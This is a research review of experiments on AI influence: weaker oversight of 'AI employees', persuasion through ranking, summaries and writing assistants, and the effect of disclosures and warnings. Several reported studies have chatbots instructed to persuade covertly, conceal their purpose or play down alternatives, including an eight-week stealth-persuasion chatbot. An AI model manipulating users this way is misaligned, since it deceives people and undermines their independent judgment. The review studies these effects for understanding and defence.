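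Rogelberg also reports that participants assigned to the AI employee were more worried about losing their jobs and had less trust in how their employer would use AI. But in the March draft, the experiment found no effect on job worries. The link came from the first survey, in which managers whose leaders called AI a teammate or employee tended to be more worried and less trusting. This language may have caused the worry, or the firms whose leaders use it may also be the ones replacing staff.

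Krass describes the drop in F1 as a fall in "monitoring intensity", but F1 measures what managers found, not how hard they looked. A manager could read the documents just as closely and still find fewer errors, perhaps because they expected an AI employee to make different kinds of mistakes.

### Who is responsible for Kevin's mistakes?

Wiles and colleagues' main explanation is that calling an AI an employee shifts responsibility away from the manager. Wiles told Dunham that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but might blame the spreadsheet if they started calling it Steve. One manager told the researchers that when an AI agent named Kevin gets something wrong, people at the firm ask why Kevin made a mistake. Another said of an AI's errors, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

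Responsibility did shift in the subgroup, but the experiment does not show that this shift caused the weaker checking. Managers assigned responsibility only after reviewing, so those who had checked poorly might have blamed the AI to excuse themselves. To test the explanation, researchers would have to change responsibility directly, for example by telling half of the managers that they will personally answer for any remaining error.

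The results for the human employee also complicate this explanation. Across all managers, the human label raised the team's share of responsibility by 12 points, presumably because managers counted Alex as part of the team. Most of this increase came from the share that managers gave the AI in the other versions, and the manager's own share did not clearly fall. Having somebody else to blame does not seem enough to make managers careless. They may expect to answer for a subordinate's work in a way they do not for an AI's.

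Greater trust in the AI is a less convincing explanation. Managers who read about ALEX-3 were no more confident in signing off the documents, even at firms with AI agents on the org chart, where they asked for more outside review. Managers who trusted the drafts more would have little reason to ask for a second opinion. Wiles told Dunham that these managers seem to think "it's already not my job".

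Another possible cause is mind perception, the belief that something can think or feel. A name and a job might make ALEX-3 seem more like a person who can plan work and be blamed for it. Bigman and Gray's participants objected to machines making moral decisions partly because they thought machines lacked a mind. But if managers checked less only because they saw a mind behind the work, they should have checked the human's drafts least, and they didn't. Perceived mind might still help explain why managers gave ALEX-3 more of the blame. Wiles and colleagues do not report how much of a mind managers thought ALEX-3 had, so their experiment can't test this.

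### Does the label have to be believable?

The label mattered only at some firms, which none of these explanations accounts for. Wiles and colleagues argue that the label must be credible where people work. Managers at a firm where AI agents have job titles and duties may take "AI employee" literally and treat the draft as work they have delegated. The phrase may sound like marketing if the firm has no agents on its organisation chart. Wiles also suggests that managers assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee.

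The framing check fits this idea. At firms with AI agents on the chart, the estimates imply that nearly all managers who read about ALEX-3 later correctly identified it as the author, compared with about 89 per cent at other firms. That gap could be due to chance. If it is real, a simpler explanation is that the label may have had more effect at these firms partly because more managers noticed it.

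Working habits could produce the same pattern without any belief about the label. A firm that has formally introduced AI agents may also have added a second review of their output. Its managers would then have learned to check the work quickly and pass it on, and the words "AI employee" would remind them of that routine. Because the habit would come from the firm's procedures, changing the label alone might not change it for long.

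Researchers could test the effect of a credible role more directly by creating one in an experiment. Managers at ordinary firms would work with the same AI system for several weeks. Half would know it as a tool, and the other half would see it listed on the organization chart, with a job description and monthly reviews. If only the second group's checking got worse, the formal role would be the likely cause. Wiles and colleagues' comparison relies on differences that already existed between firms.

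Calling AI an employee or teammate is also different from listing it on the organisation chart. In the first survey, 31 per cent of managers said that their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, while 23 per cent worked at firms that list AI agents on the chart. Among managers at firms that list agents, about half said that their organisation frames AI as a teammate and 76 per cent said that it frames AI as a tool, as they could choose more than one description. Comparing firms that use only the language with firms that use only the chart would help to show which one matters.

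### Does a second reviewer make up the difference?

Managers who check a draft less but ask for more review are not simply deferring to the AI, because they don't treat the draft as finished. In the version of the paper that Heil read, Wiles and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect, after the game in which players pass an object on to avoid being left holding it. They suggest that asking for another review protects managers by creating a record that they did not approve the work alone.

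Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that people were "passing the buck" and creating extra work for colleagues. But under the experiment's rules, asking for help was the right choice for anyone who had found fewer than half of the errors, and the average manager had found fewer than half. At firms with AI agents on the org chart, the AI employee label raised the share of managers who made the right choice by about 17 percentage points, from roughly half.

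This does not mean that the managers had become better at judging their own work, because when most people should ask for help, anything that makes them ask more often will produce more right answers. Their choices were no more consistent with their own assessments of their work than before. This suggests that they were passing the work on by default, although the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

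Whether the firm ends up with more errors depends on the second reviewer, whom the experiment did not include. Suppose that a second reviewer finds 40 per cent of the errors that remain, and that managers' requests are unrelated to how well they did. With the tool label, the manager finds 37 per cent of the errors and asks for review half the time:

0.37 + (0.63 × 0.50 × 0.40) = 0.50

With the AI employee label, the manager finds 30 per cent and asks for review 72 per cent of the time:

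0.30 + (0.70 × 0.72 × 0.40) = 0.50

The two processes would catch the same share of errors, but the second process would need 44 per cent more second reviews. If the "AI employee" label also made the second reviewer check less carefully, so that their detection rate was 30 per cent, the share of errors caught would fall to about 45 per cent.

Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every AI agent a human owner who answers for its work, and setting minimum standards for reviewing important decisions. Both recommendations follow from the idea that managers check less when they feel less responsible. The experiment tested neither, and an owner responsible for many agents could pass on the checking as these managers did.

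## How much influence does an AI have when it selects, ranks or drafts?

An AI can change people's opinions by choosing what they read, ranking it, or suggesting the words they write, even if it never tells them what to think. In experiments, biased search rankings, AI summaries and writing assistants have all moved people towards one side of a question. Most participants in the ranking and writing experiments did not report noticing any bias. But these experiments changed what the system did, so they can't show whether calling it a curator instead of an adviser changes its influence.

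### Omission, position and wording

Suppose a town councillor asks an AI for evidence on charging drivers to enter the town centre. The AI finds ten studies and shows her six, leaving out the four in which shops lost customers. It lists the most favourable study first. It also writes that a charge elsewhere "cut traffic by 15 per cent" rather than that 85 per cent of traffic remained. Everything on her screen is true and the AI has recommended nothing, but the case for the charge looks stronger than it is.

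In a judge-advisor experiment, people can see how far the advice is from their own estimate, but the councillor sees no such gap between her view and the AI's. She forms her opinion from the evidence in front of her, so it feels like her own. People usually discount advice, but she may not if she doesn't realise she is getting any. To correct for the omission, she would have to know that the other four studies exist.

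The format may affect how easily people notice missing information. A restaurant listing can have an obvious blank where the hygiene rating should be, but in a conversation the rating may never come up. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* studied restaurant choices with some information missing, and found that presenting the information as a conversation could change what people chose. A second experiment compared screenshots from the review site Yelp with Google Assistant chats.

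A summary has to leave things out and a list has to put something first, so an omission by itself is not evidence of manipulation.

### Search rankings

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published the best-known experiments on ranking in 2015 and called their finding the "search engine manipulation effect". The abstract, reprinted in Discover's *Study shows that internet search engines have the power to swing elections*, describes five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, in which biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20 per cent or more. Communications of the ACM reports that 2,150 of them took part during India's 2014 election, and that between zero and 25 per cent of people detected the bias, depending on the experiment.

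*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports a replication that used the 2015 contest between David Cameron and Ed Miliband to become UK prime minister. Most participants were American. They read short biographies of the two men, said whom they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine, and then chose again. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but the order differed. One group saw the pages that most favoured Cameron first, another saw those that most favoured Miliband first, and a third saw pages for the two candidates in alternating order.

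These lists contained the same articles and differed only in their order. People spent much more time on the pages near the top, and an article they never open can't influence them, so ranking an article low can have much the same effect as leaving it out.

The researchers measured the shift as a relative increase:

Vote manipulation power = (supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before

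In the two biased groups, the number of people who chose the candidate their ranking favoured rose by 39.0 per cent, close to the 37.1 per cent in the 2015 experiment that this one repeated.

These percentages can sound larger than they are. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (Epstein and Li, 2024) used the same method for opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay, and found increases of 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 per cent. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, the number of people in the biased groups who held the favoured view rose from 124 to 155 out of 246 after they searched. That is a 25 per cent increase in supporters, but an increase of only about 13 percentage points in their share of the group, from 50 to 63 per cent.

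The share of people who noticed the bias also varied, at 8.1 per cent in the 2017 replication and 38.2 per cent in the experiment on artificial intelligence. The 2017 figure is probably too low, because the researchers asked whether anything about the results had bothered people, and someone could notice the slant without being bothered by it. They also counted only those whose comments used words such as "biased" or "skewed".

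Noticing the bias did not necessarily protect people from it. In the 2017 replication, support for the favoured candidate rose by 67.9 per cent among those who noticed and 36.8 per cent among the rest. Those who noticed may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read, so this doesn't mean that noticing made people more susceptible.

The effect would probably be smaller in a real election. The American participants had no vote in Britain and could not change the search query. Epstein and Li also excluded people with strong views on the topic. Real voters hear from friends, parties and rival news sources as well. Epstein is an author of all three papers, and the first two experiments in the 2024 paper date from March 2016. For both reasons, a recent replication by an independent group would be more convincing.

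### Social media feeds and AI summaries

Ranking also has effects outside the laboratory. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), 1,256 people agreed to let researchers re-rank their X feeds for ten days. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility between parties, then showed some participants more of these posts and others fewer. This changed how participants felt about political opponents, and seeing more of the posts immediately increased sadness and anger.

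Other users had written the posts, so the influence came from how the system re-ranked them. The experiment also avoided some weaknesses of a mock search engine, because participants used their own feeds over several days. However, it measured feelings, and a person can grow angrier at the other party without changing their mind about a policy.

Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results. This combines all three kinds of influence, because the AI chooses the points and the words, while the search company chooses the position. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about publicly debated health issues. The summary stressed benefits on some pages and harms on others, and a control group saw no summary.

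| Outcome | Shift from a summary of benefits | Shift from a summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.09 (could be chance) | 0.21 |
| Support for related policies | 0.04 (could be chance) | 0.23 |

The figures are shifts in the direction of the summary, in standard deviations, compared with the control group. The summary of harms seems to have had more effect on intentions and policy support, but a direct test found no clear difference between the two summaries.

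The comparison with the control group mixes the effect of having a summary with the effect of the arguments in it. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of position more directly by moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top. This increased the shift in attitudes by a further 0.17 standard deviations for the summary of harms and by 0.10 for the summary of benefits, though the second increase could be due to chance. Position made no detectable difference to intentions or policy support.

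People's existing views of AI may also affect how much it influences them. The summary of benefits shifted attitudes more among participants who trusted AI in general. Xu and colleagues did not manipulate participants' trust in AI, so this result only weakly suggests that a company could change its system's influence by describing it differently.

Even the way an AI search tool displays its sources can affect people's opinions. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025) compared four ways of showing citations with showing none. Only a sidebar that kept the sources visible beside the answer increased agreement with claims about the topic. The displays had little effect on how credible people said the tool was. Citations can help people check an answer, but the sidebar result suggests that they can also make it more persuasive.

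### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Drafting differs from ranking because the person helps write the argument that influences them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For one group, the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue that social media was good, and for the other, that it was bad.

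Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side in a given sentence. Yet they wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without using any suggestions, and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant. People who finished quickly were influenced more, but the effect was still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the post.

The participants' opinions changed as well as their posts. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

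Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant noticed that it was one-sided, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. Jakesch and colleagues call this influence "latent persuasion". They deliberately used a strongly biased assistant to see what was possible, so a commercial product with a slight slant might have much less effect.

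The researchers in that experiment did not measure opinions before the task, and they could not tell whether people were influenced by writing with the assistant or just by reading its arguments. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and their co-authors addressed both gaps in a 2026 paper in *Science Advances*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes that paper in detail.

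In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some had an AI assistant that favoured the tests, while others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. The assistant shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with a control group, more than the list did. In the second experiment, 1,097 people who had given their opinions weeks earlier wrote about the death penalty, votes for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's opinions did not change.

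Both groups saw the AI's arguments, so the comparison with the list is good evidence that drafting has an effect of its own, but it does not show why. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or working with the assistant's arguments may have made them come to mind more easily.

Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. This may be because, according to *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who write with an AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing what it presents. Someone could therefore reject every suggestion about the benefits of testing and still spend the whole session thinking about those benefits. However, participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the control group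 in other ways.

Even small shifts in opinion could add up if one company's assistant leaned the same way for everyone. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes that hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text. But the writing experiments measured opinions soon after a single task, so nobody knows whether the shifts fade within weeks or grow with repeated use.

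### Do warnings help?

Warnings reduced the effect of biased rankings but not of biased writing suggestions. When Epstein and colleagues added a banner saying which candidate the ranking favoured, the increase in that candidate's support fell from 39.0 to 22.1 per cent. It fell to 13.8 per cent when they also marked which candidate each result favoured. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the AI writing assistant's bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in opinion.

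The search alerts may have worked because people could act on them. A reader who learned that the top results favoured Cameron could scroll down and open pages that favoured Miliband, and people who saw the detailed alerts did spend more time on lower results. The writers had no second assistant arguing the other side. The timing also differed, since the alerts stayed on screen while people searched. Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might need to appear alongside the biased suggestions, but this experiment did not test that.

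Another approach is to tell people that the AI has values of its own. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short essays with an AI. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on subjects such as religion and trust. Seeing the chart reduced the AI-written share of their essays by an average of 20 per cent.

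That result concerns how much AI text people used, and the researchers did not measure whether the assistant changed their opinions. An assistant can change people's opinions even when they use none of its text, as happened with Williams-Ceci's participants who accepted no suggestions.

### Comparison with open advice

The best comparison between arranging options and arguing for one comes from a shopping study. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants chose an e-book that they expected to receive. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the books as "sponsored" and promoted them in different ways. The three groups below totalled 1,209 people, and the researchers told none of them about the promotion. The detection score is the share of books a person named as promoted that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed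 no bias scored zero.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first by a search engine | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Shown first by a chatbot, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Recommended by a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |

Listing sponsored books first in the search engine had no detectable effect, since people chose them about as often as the 20 per cent expected by chance. Persuasion had a very large effect. It was also easier to notice, although most people still missed it.

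Ranking may have mattered more in the election experiments because the top results all supported the same conclusion. Putting a randomly chosen book at the top of a list gives the reader no new reason to want it. People can also judge from a description whether a novel appeals to them, whereas most of Epstein's participants knew little about Miliband.

The curator and adviser roles in the table overlap. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to persuade, it changed how it described all the books, including the ones it wasn't recommending. It wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each of the others, and often described the others flatly or added caveats. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot played down the alternatives in these ways. The chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that the tactics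 caused people's choices, but much of its apparent success as an adviser may have come from selection and wording.

In the writing experiment, by contrast, the less obvious method had more effect. People who wrote with the biased assistant changed their opinions more than those who openly read a list of its arguments. But a list is a weak form of advice because it can't respond to what a person is thinking. Neither result supports a general rule about whether open advice is stronger.

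Comparing separate studies is harder still, partly because they report their results differently. In Jakesch and colleagues' survey, the share of people who thought social media was good for society was 10 percentage points higher with the favourable assistant. As a relative increase, the measure used in the search experiments, that is 29 per cent. This sounds much larger than a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, but both figures come from the same answers. The baselines also differ. Epstein and colleagues compared people's votes before and after a search, while Jakesch and colleagues compared people who had an assistant with people who had none.

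### Does it matter whether people think the AI is a curator?

Brief searches of arXiv and PubMed found no experiment that kept the content the same and varied only whether the AI was presented as a curator or an adviser, though one may exist. Without such an experiment, the studies on rankings, summaries and drafts show the effect of what the AI does, but the effect of its framed role remains unknown.

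A few studies come close. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* varied the AI's role but measured only whether people would use it. Gao and colleagues varied how they described a writing assistant while keeping its job the same, but they described its values, not its role, and its suggestions depended on what each person wrote. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* compared conversational agents with static text, but it measured how credible people found the information, and participants only watched or listened to someone else's supposed conversation.

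Calling an AI a curator could plausibly increase or decrease its influence. People who think it has only gathered the evidence may not ask whether its selection favors one side. But they may also treat its output as raw material and open the sources, whereas they might accept an adviser's conclusion without checking.

Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same summary and telling half of them that the AI had collected the main evidence, and the other half that this was the AI's advice. The summary would have to fit both descriptions. A text that ends with "I recommend the charge" can't pass as a neutral collection of evidence, and a plain list of links hardly counts as advice. The summaries that Xu and colleagues used would be a better starting point, because they favour one side without recommending anything.

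## Does an AI persuade less when people know who is behind it and what it wants?

Telling people that a message comes from an AI seems to do little to reduce its influence. Telling them who provides the AI has had mixed effects. In experiments on politics, warning people that the AI may be trying to persuade them has weakened its influence.

Suppose Tom asks the chatbot on his bank's website where to put his savings. If he learns that it is an AI, he may doubt that it understands his circumstances. If he learns that the bank runs it, he may wonder whether the bank earns more from some funds than others. If he learns that the bank told it to promote one fund, he has a reason to look for arguments it has left out. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) draws on the theory that people resist a message once they recognise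 an attempt to persuade them.

Some of this information could also make Tom trust the chatbot more. He may think that software is impartial, or that a bank has to answer for bad advice.

### Labelling a message as written by AI

Written messages work well for experiments on AI authorship that change only the stated author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, others read that it was a policy expert, and the rest saw no author named.

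The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, the increase was 1.0 point smaller than with the human label and 0.1 points larger than with no label, but both differences could be due to chance. The confidence interval for the comparison with no label runs from −1.7 to 2.0 points, so the AI label probably removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect.

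About 95 per cent of the AI-label group and 89 per cent of the human-label group believed what they had read about the author. However, 31 per cent of people who saw no label also thought an AI had written the message, so comparison with that group is a weaker test. The comparison with the human label avoids this problem, and there the AI label may have made the message slightly less persuasive. Among participants who believed the labels, the increase was 1.8 points smaller with the AI label, a difference just short of statistical significance. Older participants also responded 3.1 points less to the AI label than to the human one.

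The label "expert AI model" described the author as competent as well as artificial, much like Hou and Jung's descriptions of advisers. A plain "AI-generated" label might therefore reduce persuasion more than this one did.

Other experiments on AI labels have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. In another, learning that an AI had written some advice made people rate the source as less competent, but did not change their view of the advice or their intention to use it. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* reports experiments in which people who thought an opposing political view came from an AI were more open to it, more willing to share it, and less hostile towards the other side.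 This may be because an AI seems less like a political opponent than a person does.

Some of this disagreement may come from differences in what the researchers measured. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political content do not necessarily match its effect on their opinions. People may also object to AI persuasion that works. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) studied whether people in the United States and Britain consider such outreach legitimate, a separate question from whether it changes their minds.

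AI chatbots can also persuade people in conversation when those people know they are talking to an AI. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes two large studies in which chatbots changed voters' views even though every participant knew they were talking to an AI. Because everyone knew, these studies can't show whether the chatbots would have been more persuasive if participants had thought they were talking to a human.

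### A bank's chatbot with something to gain

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested whether people discount an AI's advice when its provider has a financial interest in their decision. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that followed the same imaginary share index but charged different fees. One took 2 units from each payment and 9 per cent of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3 per cent.

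The better fund depends only on how much the person invests. For someone who pays in 50 units each time, the fund with the lower payment fee is better:

(50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7, compared with (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7

The other fund is better for someone who pays in 80 units, by 71.8 to 71.0, but worse for someone who pays in less than about 67. The index multiplies both results by the same amount, so the better fund pays more whatever the market does, and researchers can tell whether the advice helped.

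The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and the researchers randomly chose which fund it would promote. In the neutral version, investors knew only that they were talking to an AI adviser. In the bank version, they read that their bank provided the chatbot and that a participant playing the bank would get a bonus depending on which fund they chose. They did not learn which fund earned the bonus. Other investors chatted with human advisers, who earned a £2.50 commission if the investor chose the fund they had to promote. These investors also knew that a bonus was at stake.

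| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the other one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 53 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 55 points |
| Ordinary participant | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31 points |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% | 44 points |

Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot therefore raised that share by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by about 29 when it promoted the worse one.

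The bank's chatbot had a gap about 2 points larger than the neutral chatbot's, although Greubel and colleagues expected it to have less influence. Based on their standard errors, its true gap could be anywhere from about 7 points smaller to 11 points larger than the neutral chatbot's. The bank disclosure is therefore unlikely to have removed more than about a seventh of the chatbot's influence. The researchers ran the versions on different days instead of assigning people to them at random, but adjusting for differences between the groups barely changed the result.

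The disclosure may have had so little effect because it was vague. Investors knew that the bank had an interest in their decision, but not that the chatbot was promoting the fund that paid the bonus. The bank's name may also have reassured some people while its bonus worried others, and these reactions could have cancelled each other out.

Jonaityte (2026), in *Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice*, designed an experiment to test the opposite prediction, that people will follow a bank's advice more closely than an independent provider's because a bank seems more accountable. Every participant sees the same recommended split between cash, bonds and shares. The experiment varies whether the adviser belongs to a bank or is independent and whether the advice includes a short disclaimer, then measures how far each person's final choice differs from the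 recommendation. Because the recommendation never changes, this design isolates the effect of the provider's name better than live conversations do. However, Jonaityte describes the results in the February 2026 draft as simulated placeholders, so the paper provides no evidence yet for either prediction.

Neither design fully separates a bank's reputation from its conflict of interest. Researchers could separate the two by adding one condition with a bank that has nothing to gain and another with an unnamed provider that earns a commission.

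Being able to choose well without help gave investors little protection against a chatbot that promoted the worse fund. Among those who paid in at least 67 units, 88 per cent chose the better fund without advice, but only 48 per cent did when either chatbot promoted the worse one. Some of those without advice may have chosen correctly without fully understanding the choice, because for people paying in that much, the better fund also had the lower management fee, which is a familiar thing to look for.

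Human advisers had less influence than the bank's chatbot. The difference was smaller for professional advisers, but it is uncertain because the professional group had only 200 investors. The humans wrote their own advice, so this comparison does not show that people trust an AI label more than a human one. GPT-5 mini rated the conversations for persuasiveness without being told which advisers were human, and gave the AI's advice an average of 6.2 out of 9 and the humans' advice 4.7. A model might rate text like its own more highly, but ratings by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were similar.

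### When the provider seems to favour the other side

An AI can lose influence when information about its source gives people a reason to think it is against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to persuade them of the consensus among economists.

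Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources that favoured the opposing party. A second read a stronger version that included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. A third read only about a general bias that AI companies try to correct, and a control group saw no message.

In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among people who saw the lighter message about party bias (23 per cent less than in the control group) and by 0.86 points among those who saw the stronger one (28 per cent less). Both messages also reduced persuasion compared with the message about general bias. People who saw the stronger version wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, so they were still paying attention.

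This resistance did not improve their judgment by the study's standard, because ChatGPT was arguing for the view most economists hold. In the control group, 34 per cent of people completely abandoned their misconception, compared with 22 per cent of those given the stronger message.

### Adding a banker to the AI's advice

Telling people who is behind an AI can also increase its influence. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021 field experiment with customers visiting two branches of a large German savings bank. Customers decided whether to invest in each of ten personal loans, received advice and decided again. They had €100 to invest in each loan, and some of them, chosen by lottery, received the outcome of one decision in real money.

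Some of the 130 customers in the analysis received advice from an AI. Others received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI and had the final say. A third group received the banker's advice without learning that the banker had used AI.

Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from the banker and the AI together than when it came from the AI alone. The two groups received different advice on some loans, which may explain part of the gap. But on the four loans where the advice was identical, 79 per cent of decisions matched it when it came from the banker and the AI, compared with 68 per cent when it came from the AI alone.

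The descriptions differed in more than the banker's involvement, so Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment with tighter controls. Everyone saw the same advice and read that it was right about 70 per cent of the time. In the 87 responses they analysed, 71 per cent of decisions matched the advice when the banker was involved, compared with 65 per cent when the banker was not. The raw difference could be due to chance, but it was clearer after they adjusted for participants' first answers and other characteristics.

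Yang and colleagues think people followed the banker because a human's involvement makes them feel more comfortable with a risky decision. The reason does not seem to be that people expected two advisers to be more accurate than one. In the field experiment, customers followed the combined advice no more than the same advice from a banker who did not mention the AI.

Their result seems to conflict with Greubel and colleagues' finding that human advisers had less influence than a chatbot. But Greubel's advisers had to produce their own arguments, while Yang's banker endorsed advice that was similar to the AI's and about as accurate. A bank could therefore make its AI's advice more influential by having an employee approve it, even if this did not improve the advice.

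### Disclosing that the AI aims to persuade

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compares an AI label with a disclosure of intent. Participants discussed a British policy issue with a chatbot instructed to change their minds and hide that goal. One group saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. The label followed the logic of Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI. Another group saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its purpose. Disclosing this intent reduced persuasion.

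A more general warning can also make an AI less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which an AI argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political topics. Some participants first read that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt the models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

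Warnings reduced the change in people's views by an average of 48 per cent (confidence interval 37 to 59 per cent). This figure is the average of the percentage reductions on different topics. In absolute terms, warnings reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an average change of about 8 points without a warning. The two averages weight the topics differently, but judging by the second, the protection may sometimes be smaller than 48 per cent.

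In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the AI would take made no detectable difference beyond the general warning, with reductions of 3.5 and 3.2 points. DiGiuseppe and Robison, by contrast, found that naming a political direction in their message did matter. Their general message described a bias that companies try to correct, while Orchinik and Rand's warning described possible manipulation. People may become more cautious when they suspect deliberate influence than when they hear about a technical flaw, but neither experiment tested this.

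Warnings have worked less well outside political conversations. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, one group learned that the chatbot would promote certain books and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. In this group, 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent of those who used the same persuasive chatbot without a warning. The difference could be due to chance, since the reported standard errors are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 percentage points to a rise of 1.

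A sponsorship label gives people little reason to reject a book, because a sponsored book can still be enjoyable. A warning about one-sided political arguments gives them a clearer reason to consider the other side. But warnings don't always work. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' biased writing assistant also promoted political views, and warnings did not reduce its influence.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

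Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that hidden AI persuasion had far less effect than an openly persuasive conversation, even though people might be expected to resist an AI less when they don't recognise its purpose. For their paper, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they built a general-purpose chatbot, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of these users to different versions for another eight weeks.

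One group used a version of the chatbot with instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The other groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of these other groups also had a single conversation with a different chatbot that openly challenged their view.

The covert version shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate could be due to chance (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

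The two groups differed in how much argument they encountered as well as in how obvious the persuasion was, so this result does not show that people are more easily persuaded when they know what an AI wants. Forty per cent of the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. When it did, the sentences that named the policy came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The covert chatbot brought up the subject in passing, perhaps while helping someone with their finances, whereas the open conversation was entirely about basic income. The open conversation also took place just before people answered the final questions, when any effect should have been strongest.

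Several further estimates suggest that exposure and focus explain part of the gap:

| What the estimate covers | Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Everyone with the covert chatbot | 0.034 |
| People who encountered its argument because of their assignment | 0.068 |
| The same estimate, for people whose last opening came within a day of the survey | 0.14 |
| A different topic, social media, which people received payment to discuss | 0.17 |
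| One open conversation about basic income | 0.36 |

The estimate for recent openings is less reliable because it depends on what people chose to discuss. The social media result comes from an earlier test on the same platform, in which the chatbot gave either a favourable or a balanced view. It shows that similar instructions can have a larger effect when people focus on the topic, although opinions about social media may also be easier to change.

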